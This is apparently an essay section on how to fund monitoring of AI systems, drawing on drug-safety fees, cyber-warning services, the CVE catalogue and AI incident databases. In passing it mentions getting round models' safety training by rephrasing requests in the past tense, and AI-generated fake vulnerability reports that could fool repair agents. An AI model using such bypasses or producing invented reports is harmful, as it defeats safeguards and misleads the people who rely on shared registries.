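The European Union charges for monitoring directly. According to EUbusiness, laws adopted in 2010 gave the European Medicines Agency new work in pharmacovigilance (monitoring the safety of medicines in use) and required industry fees to finance it. In 2014 the European Union created two kinds of fee. Companies paid one when the agency assessed a safety report, a study or a suspected problem involving their medicines. The other was an annual fee for work that benefits all companies with medicines on sale, such as the shared computer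 systems.

The annual fee was small, initially €67 for each "chargeable unit" (roughly one company's version of a medicine in one country). A company that sold a medicine in 20 countries would therefore pay €1,340 a year. Companies selling the same substance shared the €19,500 cost of assessing each routine safety report.

The European Union replaced this law in 2024 with a single framework for all the agency's fees, which has applied since January 2025. Medicines that the EU authorises centrally also carry an annual fee, according to the European Medicines Agency.

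American companies also pay annual fees on medicines already on sale, and those fees are far larger than the EU's. But the FDA can spend a program fee on reviewing another company's new drug, whereas the EU created its 2014 fees only to fund monitoring. When safety assessments increase in the EU, so does the fee income that pays for them, and part of that income goes to the national regulators that do the work. EU legislators also wrote the amounts in euros into the law, with no five-yearly agreement in which the industry pays for the regulator to meet deadlines.

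A dedicated fee stops the regulator from taking that money away from monitoring to meet a deadline for other work, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitoring will be good.

### What to write into a fee for AI

US drug fees paid for fast review because the drug companies that paid them negotiated for it. Those companies had little reason to ask for more monitoring of their own products, and patients weren't a party to the agreement. A fee for AI would probably have the same result unless the law required monitoring from the start.

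That law could reserve part of the revenue for monitoring, say a third, and require the regulator to account for it separately. It could also set goals for monitoring, such as answering 95% of serious reports within two days and deciding within a month whether to investigate. The fee formula should count incident reports as workload, so that fees rise to cover the cost of assessing them. If each report takes two hours to assess at $100 an hour, an increase from 10,000 to 50,000 reports a year would raise that cost from $2 million to $10 million.

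The dispute over drug deadlines is a reason to be careful with these goals, because an investigator who has to finish in thirty days may close difficult cases too early. Arnold & Porter note that the draft drug agreement includes a discretionary one-time extension of a review deadline. Investigations of AI incidents could allow a similar extension, with a published reason for each one.

The larger difficulty is that AI has no general approval step. A drug maker can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so the agency can demand payment with the application. Developers release most general-purpose models without asking a regulator for approval, so they have no reason to volunteer a fee for a faster decision. A legislature would have to impose the fee, which would then be hard to distinguish from a levy.

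Some AI products do need approval. If the FDA treated the medicine app as a medical device similar to one already on the market, the app firm would pay $28,653 for the review, or $7,163 if it were a small business, according to the 2027 rates in RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Makers of some devices that go through the FDA's strictest review also pay a $22,286 fee for annual reports after approval. These fees could help fund monitoring of medical AI, but they wouldn't cover the general-purpose model the app runs on, because its developer never applied to the FDA.

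For general-purpose models, the program fee is a better example than the application fee. It depends only on a product being on the market, and it raises 80% of the money from drug makers. A regulator could charge developers an annual fee for each model in wide use, starting when they register it.

A similar fee on AI models would need a sensible definition of a model, since a developer may sell the same one in several sizes and dozens of versions. The FDA's limit of five fees per approval is a simple way to stop the bill from growing with every variant.

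Regulators should not charge developers a fee for updating an AI system. The FDA charges no application fee when a company asks to change an approved drug, and such an exemption matters even more for AI because developers change their models so often. In the medicine-app case, the developer fixed the fault by restoring the old version. A $50,000 fee for each change would have given it a reason to delay the repair until its next update, while the app went on telling people to stop taking their tablets.

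## Charging the people and organisations that use AI

The people and organisations that use AI could also pay for monitoring. They benefit when someone catches a fault early, and they often know things the developer doesn't. In the medicine-app case, the hospital had the record of the stroke and the app firm had the recent conversations. A charge based on use suits costs that rise with use, such as checking conversations, better than fixed costs, such as an investigation team.

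Users may already pay part of a levy on developers through higher prices. But they can refuse to buy a monitoring service they don't want.

### Hospitals that monitor their own AI

A hospital has to do some monitoring itself, because an AI tool that passed its tests may work less well on that hospital's patients and machines. Radiologists, for example, use AI to help spot bleeding in the brain on scans. Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms* explains that the performance of such tools changes over time because departments replace scanners and change their protocols. The developer may not hear about these changes.

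Checking a tool properly takes skilled staff. Jonathan Lu and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2022 that auditing two models for reliability and fairness took 115 hours over eight to ten months. The models help doctors decide which patients to talk to about care near the end of life. At $100 an hour, the audit would cost $11,500. A hospital that audited 20 such models every year would spend $115,000 a year, although repeat audits should be quicker.

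Many hospitals have no obvious budget for monitoring the AI they use. Insurers mostly pay American hospitals for treating patients, so checking software brings in little or no extra income. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have run these tests, which suggests that money is part of the reason others had not.

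A registry can make monitoring cheaper. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, launched one called Assess-AI in November 2024. Members send in the AI tool's results, patient and scan details, and information from the radiologist's report, according to the ACR (2024). In return, they can track the tool's performance at their own site and compare it with combined national figures from sites that use the same or similar products.

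Suppose a tool's readings differ from the radiologists' on 8% of scans at one hospital and on 3% nationally. The hospital then has a reason to check its scanner settings that it wouldn't have had if it knew only its own rate. A difference doesn't show which reading was right, though, and a radiologist who sees the tool's reading first may be inclined to agree with it.

A hospital new to the American College of Radiology's registries pays a one-time registration fee of $500. The connecting software is free to install, but the college charges for some of the services that run through it. The hospital also has to pay staff to look at the results and act on them. There is a good case for keeping the fees low, because every hospital that joins improves the comparison for all the others.

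Large organisations may still find it easier to take part. The ACR runs ARCH-AI, which recognises practices that have systems in place to use AI well. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined, an average of about 44 facilities each. In 2026 the ACR approved a practice standard for imaging AI, according to The ICE Community (2026). A standard may push smaller practices to monitor their AI, but they would still have to pay for it.

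The ACR has also made recommendations to the White House, described in Radiology Business' *Monitoring, reimbursement and transparency*. The ACR called for national AI registries and raised the question of payment by Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. If public insurers paid for monitoring, taxpayers would cover much of the cost.

### A warning service that began to charge

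Cyberattack warnings for US state and local governments recently changed abruptly from free to paid. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) collects information about attacks from its members and warns the others. Its staff also watch for attacks around the clock and help members recover. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it, and federal money kept membership free for about two decades.

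The federal government withdrew this money in 2025. The funding agreement was worth $48.5 million a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. The administration revoked $10 million in March, calling the work redundant, and let the rest expire at the end of September. The Center for Internet Security spent about $1 million a month of its own money to keep the service going, and introduced annual fees. The table shows some of the prices in the center's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*.

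| Who joins | Annual price |
|---|---|
| One organisation with a budget under $25 million | $1,495 |
| One organisation with a budget over $1 billion | $29,995 |
| A whole state with fewer than 1 million people | $175,000 |
| A whole state with 15 to 25 million people | $850,000 |

The MS-ISAC had 18,574 members when federal funding ended, including every state and territory. Eight months later it had 5,618, a fall of 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. About half of those belonged because their state had bought a membership for all its local bodies. The Center for Internet Security puts membership at close to 28,000, but it counts every organisation entitled to join through a statewide membership, whether or not it has enrolled.

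Members left for different reasons. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership was poor value. Colorado and Michigan also left. Many local governments put off joining to see whether their state would pay for them. This is sensible for each town but leaves the service short of money.

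Before the change, 95% of members said their security would suffer without the service, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states' access to critical cyber resources*. This probably overstates how much they valued it, because praising a free service in a survey didn't commit them to paying for it. But some towns may have valued the service and still been unable to pay for it.

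Bad timing explains some of the losses. Some states had already passed their budgets for the year, and in August 2025 the government barred local bodies from spending federal cybersecurity grants on membership. The government has since relaxed that rule, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. Many states also began new budgets in July 2026. Even so, the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) counted sixteen statewide memberships in November, only one more than in late spring.

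When members leave, the service receives fewer reports of attacks. This seems to have done little damage so far. The amount of data from members' security equipment had fallen only slightly by mid-2026, and the head of the Center for Internet Security said the service's warnings were as good as before, though he has an interest in saying so.

The cost per member is a bigger worry, because it rises as membership falls. A fixed cost of $12 million a year is about $650 each for 18,574 members and about $2,140 each for 5,618. If the service raises its prices to cover the difference, more members may leave. A Senate bill introduced in June 2026 would avoid this by restoring free access with a federal grant of $50 million a year, according to ITIF's *Congress Can Strengthen State and Local Cybersecurity in One Bill* (2026).

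### A charge on AI output

Users could not opt out of a compulsory charge. One proposal is a token tax, which adds a small amount to the price of the text that an AI model processes or produces. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes it as a percentage of the provider's bill for tokens, so a 10% tax on a $1 bill would be 10 cents. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) classes it as a user fee, meaning a charge on users.

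Supporters of a tax on AI use mostly want to spend the revenue on things other than monitoring. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers such a tax as a source of general revenue if AI displaces workers and labour tax revenue falls. A US bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) would spend the proceeds on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. For the tax to fund monitoring, a legislature would have to reserve part of the revenue for it.

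Korinek and Lockwood would tax final consumers but not businesses, arguing that a tax on business inputs distorts how companies produce things. For instance, a clinic might give up a money-saving AI tool just because the tax made it slightly more expensive than doing the work by hand.

This argument is weaker for a charge that pays for monitoring. Korinek and Lockwood leave aside taxes meant to make companies account for the harm they cause. If a clinic's use of AI creates work for investigators, a charge that covers this work makes the tool's price reflect its full cost. Exempting businesses would also excuse banks and hospitals, whose mistakes with AI can be serious. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists the token tax among the taxes paid by AI companies and enterprise users.

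The revenue depends on the tax rate *r*, the average price per token *p* and the number of taxed tokens *N*:

revenue = *r* × *p* × *N*.

Suppose the tax is 1% and the average price is $1 per million tokens, an invented figure. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI handles 2.5 billion prompts a day, at about 750 tokens each including the reply. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an estimate of 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day worldwide in mid-2025.

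| Tokens taxed | Tokens per day | Sales per year | Revenue from a 1% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompts and replies | 1.9 trillion | $684 million | $6.8 million |
| Whole world, low estimate | 10 trillion | $3.65 billion | $36.5 million |
| Whole world, high estimate | 100 trillion | $36.5 billion | $365 million |
| A fifth of the high estimate, with businesses exempt | 20 trillion | $7.3 billion | $73 million |

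The amount in the last row would cover the $60 million office in the levy example. People use far more AI now than in mid-2025, but a single country could tax only its own share of worldwide use.

The calculation also assumes that customers pay for every token. Many people use AI for free or pay a fixed monthly subscription, so they have no token bill to which a government could add a percentage. A flat charge per token, collected from the provider, would cover these users. At the high estimate, raising $60 million would take a charge of about 0.16 cents per million tokens. But this charge would be hard to distinguish from a usage-based levy on developers.

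Tokens are also awkward to tax. The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so some speakers would pay more for the same answer. Providers could misreport their token counts. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model check the count. If it can't, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed, it would inspect the system more closely. Taxing models that people run on their own computers remains an unsolved problem. The tax should exclude tokens that only safety filters read, because taxing them would make monitoring more expensive.

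### Insurance premiums

Insurance premiums can pay for monitoring indirectly. Insurers pay claims, so they have a reason to prevent them and can spend part of each premium doing so. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer founded in 1866, built its business on inspecting the boilers it covered.

Some AI insurers already require testing. In 2025 Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected, and it assesses each tool before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links its cover to a standard that requires repeated testing. Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk by excluding AI from their cover, which leaves them little reason to pay for monitoring it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI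 from general liability cover.

Even small premiums could add up to a useful monitoring budget. If 5,000 app firms each paid $4,000 a year and their insurer spent a tenth of that on monitoring, it would have $2 million a year, enough for the shared investigation team described earlier. The insurer would also see claims from many firms and might notice that several involve the same model.

But an insurer watches for harm that leads to claims. If the retired man's family never connects his stroke to the app, or can't prove the connection, the insurer loses nothing. It may also keep what it learns to itself, because good claims data help it set better prices than its competitors. Premiums are therefore more promising for funding checks on each customer's system than for funding public warnings.

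### Whether lower prices for small users are enough

Charging for warnings may exclude those who need them most. Robert Beach, a city technology chief who sits on the MS-ISAC's executive committee, told Cybersecurity Dive that the local governments most in need of its help would find it hardest to pay. Those that don't join may also pay more for insurance, because cyber insurers consider whether a customer belongs to such a service.

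The usual reply is to charge small organisations less. Health-ISAC, a similar service for the health sector, charges $2,400 a year to organisations with revenue under $100 million and $10,000 to those with $100 million to $1 billion, and gives both groups the same benefits. The MS-ISAC also had tiered prices from the start, yet most of its members left.

Under these tiers, small governments can pay a larger share of their budgets than large ones. A town with a budget of $1 million pays 0.15% of it to join the MS-ISAC, while a county with a budget just over $1 billion pays 0.003%. Organisations in the lowest tier can ask for a free first year, but only 254 of the 1,592 members in that tier were receiving free or discounted membership in mid-2026. The total fall in membership doesn't show whether small members left at a higher rate than large ones. But a town with no technical staff may not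 know that it can apply for help, or that the service exists.

Statewide membership deals with this better because no town has to apply for a discount. In a large state, it costs $400 to $900 per local body, well below the lowest individual price. But it fails when the state leaves, as Washington did.

Organisations that don't pay still receive some warnings, but later than members. According to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*, urgent advisories typically appear on its website within 72 hours of going to members, and edited versions of its longer reports come out after about two weeks. The delay gives organisations a reason to join, but it leaves everyone else exposed for longer. If an AI registry held back its report on the medicine-app fault for two weeks, users of other apps might keep following dangerous advice during that time.

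It would be safer to send warnings to everyone at once and charge for services that benefit one customer, such as monitoring its network or helping it after an attack. OpenSSL's support contracts work this way, and the main public catalogues of software flaws are free to read. The MS-ISAC sells extra services, including network monitoring from $930 a month, but only to members.

Free membership for the smallest organisations doesn't have to cost much either. At full price, all 1,592 members in the lowest tier would pay a total of $2.4 million a year, about as much as the Center for Internet Security was spending every ten weeks to run the service in 2025. Bringing back the thousands of organisations that left would cost more if they needed help after attacks, but adding them to the mailing list for warnings would cost almost nothing.

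## Shared registries: how software flaws are catalogued and paid for

The US government pays for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the world's main catalogue of software flaws, so anyone can read it for free. Since 1999, CVE has given publicly known flaws standard numbers so that a software maker, a hospital and a security firm can tell when they are discussing the same one. It is the obvious model for a registry of AI faults, but its funding covers little beyond the catalogue. Others have to pay to find and repair flaws, and AI has made finding them much cheaper.

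### One flaw from discovery to repair

Anthropic's Claude models recently found a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library known for the Heartbleed bug. The flaw was in a function that checks signed messages. If a message didn't specify a method for computing its digital fingerprint, the function released a block of memory that another part of the program was still using. Attackers can sometimes exploit this kind of mistake to crash a program or take it over.

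Anthropic paid to find the flaw. According to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), one of six outside security firms usually then reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the people who maintain the software. Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without this check.

A "numbering authority" then gives the flaw a number, in this case CVE-2026-45447, and a description. More than 530 organisations have this role, including software companies, research groups and national agencies, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). They pay their own staff to do this work. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs the central system with funding from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

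Within about an hour, the record reaches the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. Analysts then add details such as a severity score and the affected versions (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Security tools use these details to check whether a hospital, for example, is running the faulty version.

After a flaw in a software library is catalogued, the maintainers still have to write, test and release a fix, and everyone who uses the library has to install it.

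| Step | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers, security firms, AI companies | Their employers or customers, or nobody |
| Number and description | Numbering authorities | The authorities themselves |
| Central catalogue | MITRE | CISA |
| Severity and affected versions | NIST, with similar work by CISA and private firms | US taxpayers, customers of the firms |
| Warning | Software makers, CISA, security firms | Their own budgets |
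| Repair | Maintainers, then every user who installs the fix | Employers, customers, donors, or nobody |

### The funding crisis of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, MITRE said that federal funding for running the CVE catalogue would end the next day. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* reports that late that night CISA extended the contract by 11 months. CISA later blamed the near-lapse on a broad review of its contracts and said that operations had continued without disruption.

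The contract was worth up to $57.8 million, according to federal spending records. It also covered related work, such as a list of common types of software weakness. If that sum covered two years, the catalogue cost at most about $29 million a year.

CISA announced the extension on Wednesday. Hours earlier, some members of CVE's board had said they would set up a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme. They objected that a resource the whole world relies on had a single government sponsor. The Stack reported that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering system at about the same time.

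The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. The database relies on CVE numbers, so it is only a partial substitute for the CVE programme. ENISA has also taken a larger part in CVE. It now oversees some European numbering authorities and wants the same rank in the programme as CISA and MITRE. About a fifth of all numbering authorities are in Europe, so Europeans already do a good deal of the work, although the US pays for the central system.

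### The new contract and what remains secret

CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract by March 2026, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Sources said CVE now appeared to have a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, said the program had previously competed for leftover money. The foundation began to reconsider its plans.

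The amount of funding is still undisclosed, as is how CISA will measure the programme's performance. One board member repeatedly asked to see the contract, and MITRE refused, citing legal protections. A freedom of information request had also gone unanswered. The board mainly advises, while MITRE makes the final decisions. Without these details, even the programme's own advisers can't judge whether the money is enough or well spent.

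A protected budget line may also be less secure than it sounds. In a mid-2026 article for the security company runZero (2026), CVE board member Tod Beardsley still described CISA as paying for CVE from year to year. CISA can put CVE ahead of its other projects, but Congress sets the agency's budget every year and could cut it.

Two members of Congress tried to give the programme a firmer legal basis through an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have let CISA keep money for CVE until it was spent, rather than lose it at the end of the year. It would also have allowed voluntary contributions from other countries. In return, CISA would have gained control of the programme and the power to appoint many of its board members. Beardsley liked much of the plan but worried that explicit US control might push other countries to build rival systems. The amendment never reached a vote because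 the House Rules Committee left it off the list for debate in July.

Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose CISA office helps oversee CVE, welcomed the idea of a law but warned against fixing too many details in it. Secure funding also doesn't guarantee that experienced staff will stay. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Cerkovnik was leaving the agency by October.

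### How AI changed the workload

Published totals of new CVE records for 2026 differ mainly because they refer to different dates. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) gives more than 67,000 by 18 September, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 93,450 by 9 November. If both totals count the same things, the pace rose from about 260 records a day before 18 September to about 500 a day afterwards. At that later rate, the year's total would have passed a September full-year forecast of 96,000 by mid-November.

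Counting methods can differ too. Some totals count flaws by the year in the flaw's number and others by publication date. The two years can differ because a company may reserve a number in one year and publish the record in the next. Some totals also include records that the programme later rejected.

NIST had fallen behind well before this. In April 2025 it set aside records from before 2018 to concentrate on newer ones. Submissions to its database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in early 2026 they were a third higher than a year earlier. Without more staff or automation, a team that could spend an hour on each record in 2020 would have had about 17 minutes by 2025.

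In August 2026 NIST asked the public 30 questions about how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database, with responses due by 13 October. One response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, argues for structural changes to the whole CVE system.

Some of the new records describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm JFrog examined 55 CVE records from a single online code repository and concluded that AI had invented 54 of them. They included supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program, and one had the maximum severity score of 10. The invented records still reached NIST's database. Constantin warns that AI agents that repair software may be especially easy to fool. Everyone who relies on the catalogue may have to spend time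 ruling out a false record that took almost no effort to create.

CISA published a plan for better records in September. It covers governance, participation, technical systems and the content of records, but its measures of success have no targets or deadlines. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes experts who support the aims but doubt the plan. One said that a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software, and that the plan would not change this. Without that name, a security tool may be unable to match the record to an organisation's installed software. Another pointed out that CISA could already publish many of the proposed measures but doesn't.

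The programme is also trying out selected AI companies as numbering authorities for flaws that their own models find. This makes the companies pay for work that would otherwise fall on others. But a company that advertises how many flaws its models can find has a reason to number doubtful flaws, so an independent reviewer should check a sample.

The US government has a separate clearinghouse project, called Gold Eagle, to coordinate the handling of flaws with the help of AI. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government had promised too much, but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because few organisations can act on 500 new records a day, but the clearinghouse would not produce any patches.

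### Why paying for discovery doesn't pay for repair

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, shows how much faster software flaws can be found than fixed. It gives security researchers and companies access to Anthropic's strongest models to look for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a running count. The table shows the count as of 2 November.

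| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

About 3,200 of the reports went straight to maintainers and may include false alarms.

A press article, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), gives a much lower figure for repairs. It reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sources and found that 217 is the number with the status "fixed", while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is probably the better measure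 of repair, but it may give Anthropic too much credit. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, it includes any patch that arrived after the report, and someone else may have prompted that patch.

Maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws by the higher count and 4% by the lower, and the gap between reports and fixes has grown. On 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the next five months or so, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day. The number of reports without a fix tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At three fixes a day, clearing them would take about four years even if no more arrived.

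That estimate is too pessimistic in some ways. Many reports are recent, and patches take time. Other reports will never need a fix. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. He received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also has an interest in finding fault with a rival source.

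But a false report still takes up a maintainer's time. If each check takes two hours, checking curl's 45 reports would take more than two working weeks. Severity ratings don't help much in choosing where to start. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Since late October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly because so many were arriving. This saves work, but attackers can read about some real flaws before there is a fix.

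Large companies seem to cope better. In May, Anthropic said that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies can assign paid engineers to the problem, and their customers expect them to.

### Who pays the maintainers

Many maintainers are volunteers, and others work for companies that need the software. Stenberg, for example, works for wolfSSL, which sells support for curl. OpenSSL relies mainly on support contracts. Germany's government funds some projects through its Sovereign Tech Agency, and donors such as Alpha-Omega pay for audits and security staff.

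AI companies now contribute as well. In March 2026 a group including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open-source security, partly to help maintainers handle the growing number of reports. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it offered up to $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. The credits aren't cash, and users can spend them on writing patches as well as finding flaws, but they were worth up to 25 times the donations to the organisations that support maintainers.

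A rough estimate suggests that repair would not need as much funding as discovery. If each of the 5,087 reports takes two hours to check, 4,000 of them need a ten-hour fix, and an hour costs $100, checking would cost about $1 million and repair $4 million. Together, that is roughly $7,400 for each of the 680 projects. The estimate leaves out the cost to users of installing the fixes.

Money alone may not be enough, because only a few people know some of these programs well. A grant can let one of these people give up other work, but training another takes longer, and it requires steadier income than OpenSSL's sponsors provided.

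### Three ways to fund the catalogue

The CVE programme could keep its single government payer, move to a foundation with many donors, or charge the people who submit flaws. The table divides $29 million a year among different payers, assuming 100,000 new records a year and 100 hypothetical donors.

| Who pays | Cost to each |
|---|---|
| One government | $29 million |
| 100 equal donors | $290,000 |
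| Submitters | $290 per record |
| 530 numbering authorities | About $55,000 |

A single payer has the better record so far. It has kept the catalogue free for more than 26 years without a lapse, and nobody has to persuade thousands of beneficiaries to contribute. But one agency's decision can put the whole service at risk, which is why critics called CVE a "single point of failure" (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). American taxpayers also cover costs for software companies and governments worldwide. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, acknowledges in *Strengthening the CVE Program Tech Accord Statement* how heavily the programme depends on US funding and oversight.

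A foundation would spread that risk, but it would have to raise far more than similar efforts have. CVE might need 16 times as much each year as the fund that companies set up after Heartbleed. Donors could all stop giving at once in a recession. Many donors would be software companies, which may prefer mild descriptions of their own flaws. The CVE Foundation's plan has not been tested against these problems, because CISA kept paying.

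Charging submitters would discourage people from reporting invented flaws. At $290 each, the 55 records that JFrog examined would have cost their submitters about $16,000. But the charge would deter a student who had found one serious flaw and expected no reward for reporting it. Some people might instead publish the details without a number, or sell them to attackers. Billing the numbering authorities would be worse, since they already do much of the work for free and small ones could stop.

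A charge makes more sense for companies that send reports in bulk, and the money should go to the maintainers who read them. If Anthropic had paid $200 for each of its 5,087 reports, the maintainers would have received about $1 million, enough to cover two hours of checking per report. The company would also have had a reason to hold back weak findings. Small-scale researchers could send their first 50 reports a year for free.

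Government money seems the best main source of funding for the catalogue itself, provided that it lasts for several years and the contract is public. Other governments could pay a share, which would help if the US withdrew. A reserve of six months' costs, about $15 million, would give them time to take over.

### What carries over to AI behaviour

An AI registry could copy CVE's division of labour. Shared ID numbers are cheap to issue, and hundreds of organisations can issue them under common rules. But AI faults are harder to define than software flaws. If putting a request in the past tense gets around the safety training of five models, that could count as one flaw or five. People may also disagree about whether a reply is a fault at all, for example whether it flatters the user or encourages them.

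Reproducing the fault is harder too. A specially made message should trigger the OpenSSL flaw every time on an affected version, but the medicine app's model gives varied answers to the same question. Suppose the old version encourages users to stop taking their tablets in 1% of test conversations and the new one does so in 3%. An investigator would need about 770 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

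At two cents a conversation, running the test would cost about $31. A pharmacist who spent a minute on each conversation would need about 26 hours, which would cost roughly $2,600 at $100 an hour. The developer may also have withdrawn the old version, leaving nothing to compare. A registry therefore needs exact version names, which software records often lack, and a way for investigators to use old models.

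Repair may be easier for AI than for open-source software. A developer that hosts its own model has revenue and engineers, and one change can reach every customer without anyone installing a patch. A filter or new instructions may fix a fault temporarily, although retraining the model can introduce new faults. Downloaded models are more like curl, because nobody can make every user update them.

Checking reports could be the largest cost. AI systems can already test other models automatically, so a registry that accepted every result could soon receive as many doubtful reports as curl does. Investigating 10,000 reports a year at $2,600 each would cost $26 million, nearly as much as the upper estimate for CVE. To keep this affordable, the registry could require companies that report in bulk to supply the prompts, the exact model version and the results of repeated trials. An ordinary user,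 such as the retired man's daughter, should be able to submit a single conversation and leave the testing to the registry.

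## Paying for AI incident databases and reporting offices

Several public lists of AI incidents already exist, and California has a state office that receives reports of the most serious ones. These seem to cost far less than the CVE catalogue. The AI Incident Database relies on grants and volunteers, and California's governor proposed two staff to run the state's reporting channel. Budgets of this size can pay for collecting reports, but not for checking whether many of them are true.

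### Who runs the databases and who pays

The AI Incident Database held more than 1,200 incidents in November 2025, including investment scams, data leaks and car crashes, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025). Anyone can submit a report, and people add labels by hand. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) counted over 5,000 reports two months later, about four per incident, so editors also have to recognise when two articles describe the same event.

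Some of the work requires judgement. The Mozilla Foundation describes staff and volunteers debating whether a fake photo of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket counted as harm. Its maker meant it as a joke, but thousands of people believed it. Kevin Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 of the database's incidents in 2024 and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable, because news reports often leave out the cause or the technical details.

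Most of the known money for the AI Incident Database has come from donors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $100,000 to maintain it. Cause IQ, which compiles data on non-profits, recorded a $550,000 grant from the Waking Up Foundation in August 2023. Mozilla has also made an award, and a branch of UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation, became a partner in 2024, according to the database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024). The total budget is harder to establish. Another non-profit reports the spending of the database's parent body, so Granted AI's *Responsible AI Collaborative* lists the parent body with assets of $1 and income of $1.

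Costs are rising as more people use the database. In November 2025, users transferred enough data to download the whole collection nearly 80,000 times, and in December the traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free. McGregor suspects some of these users were AI agents.

McGregor doubts that philanthropic grants suit routine maintenance and hopes instead for sponsorship from companies that sell help with risk and compliance. These companies already benefit from the database. They pay Google to reach its users, and when someone searches for its web address, the whole first page of results is advertisements.

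Sponsors would get early access to data and a direct say in how the database develops. Early access does little harm if a sponsor only wants to study trends. But if an entry describes a fault that is still hurting people, delaying it for everyone else would repeat the problem with the MS-ISAC's members-only warnings.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

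1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and records details such as the type of harm and the country.
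5. Software finds the ten most similar events already listed, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

Two smaller efforts collect their entries in other ways. AIAAIC, which Charlie Pownall started in 2019, is an independent collection that depends heavily on volunteers and covers controversies as well as incidents. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, began an AI incident sharing scheme in October 2024 through a privately funded research centre. Companies can submit attacks and failures that the press never hears about, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with trusted contributors. Restricting access may make companies more candid with one another, but the medicine-app firm would learn nothing from the scheme unless it joined.

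### What the databases miss

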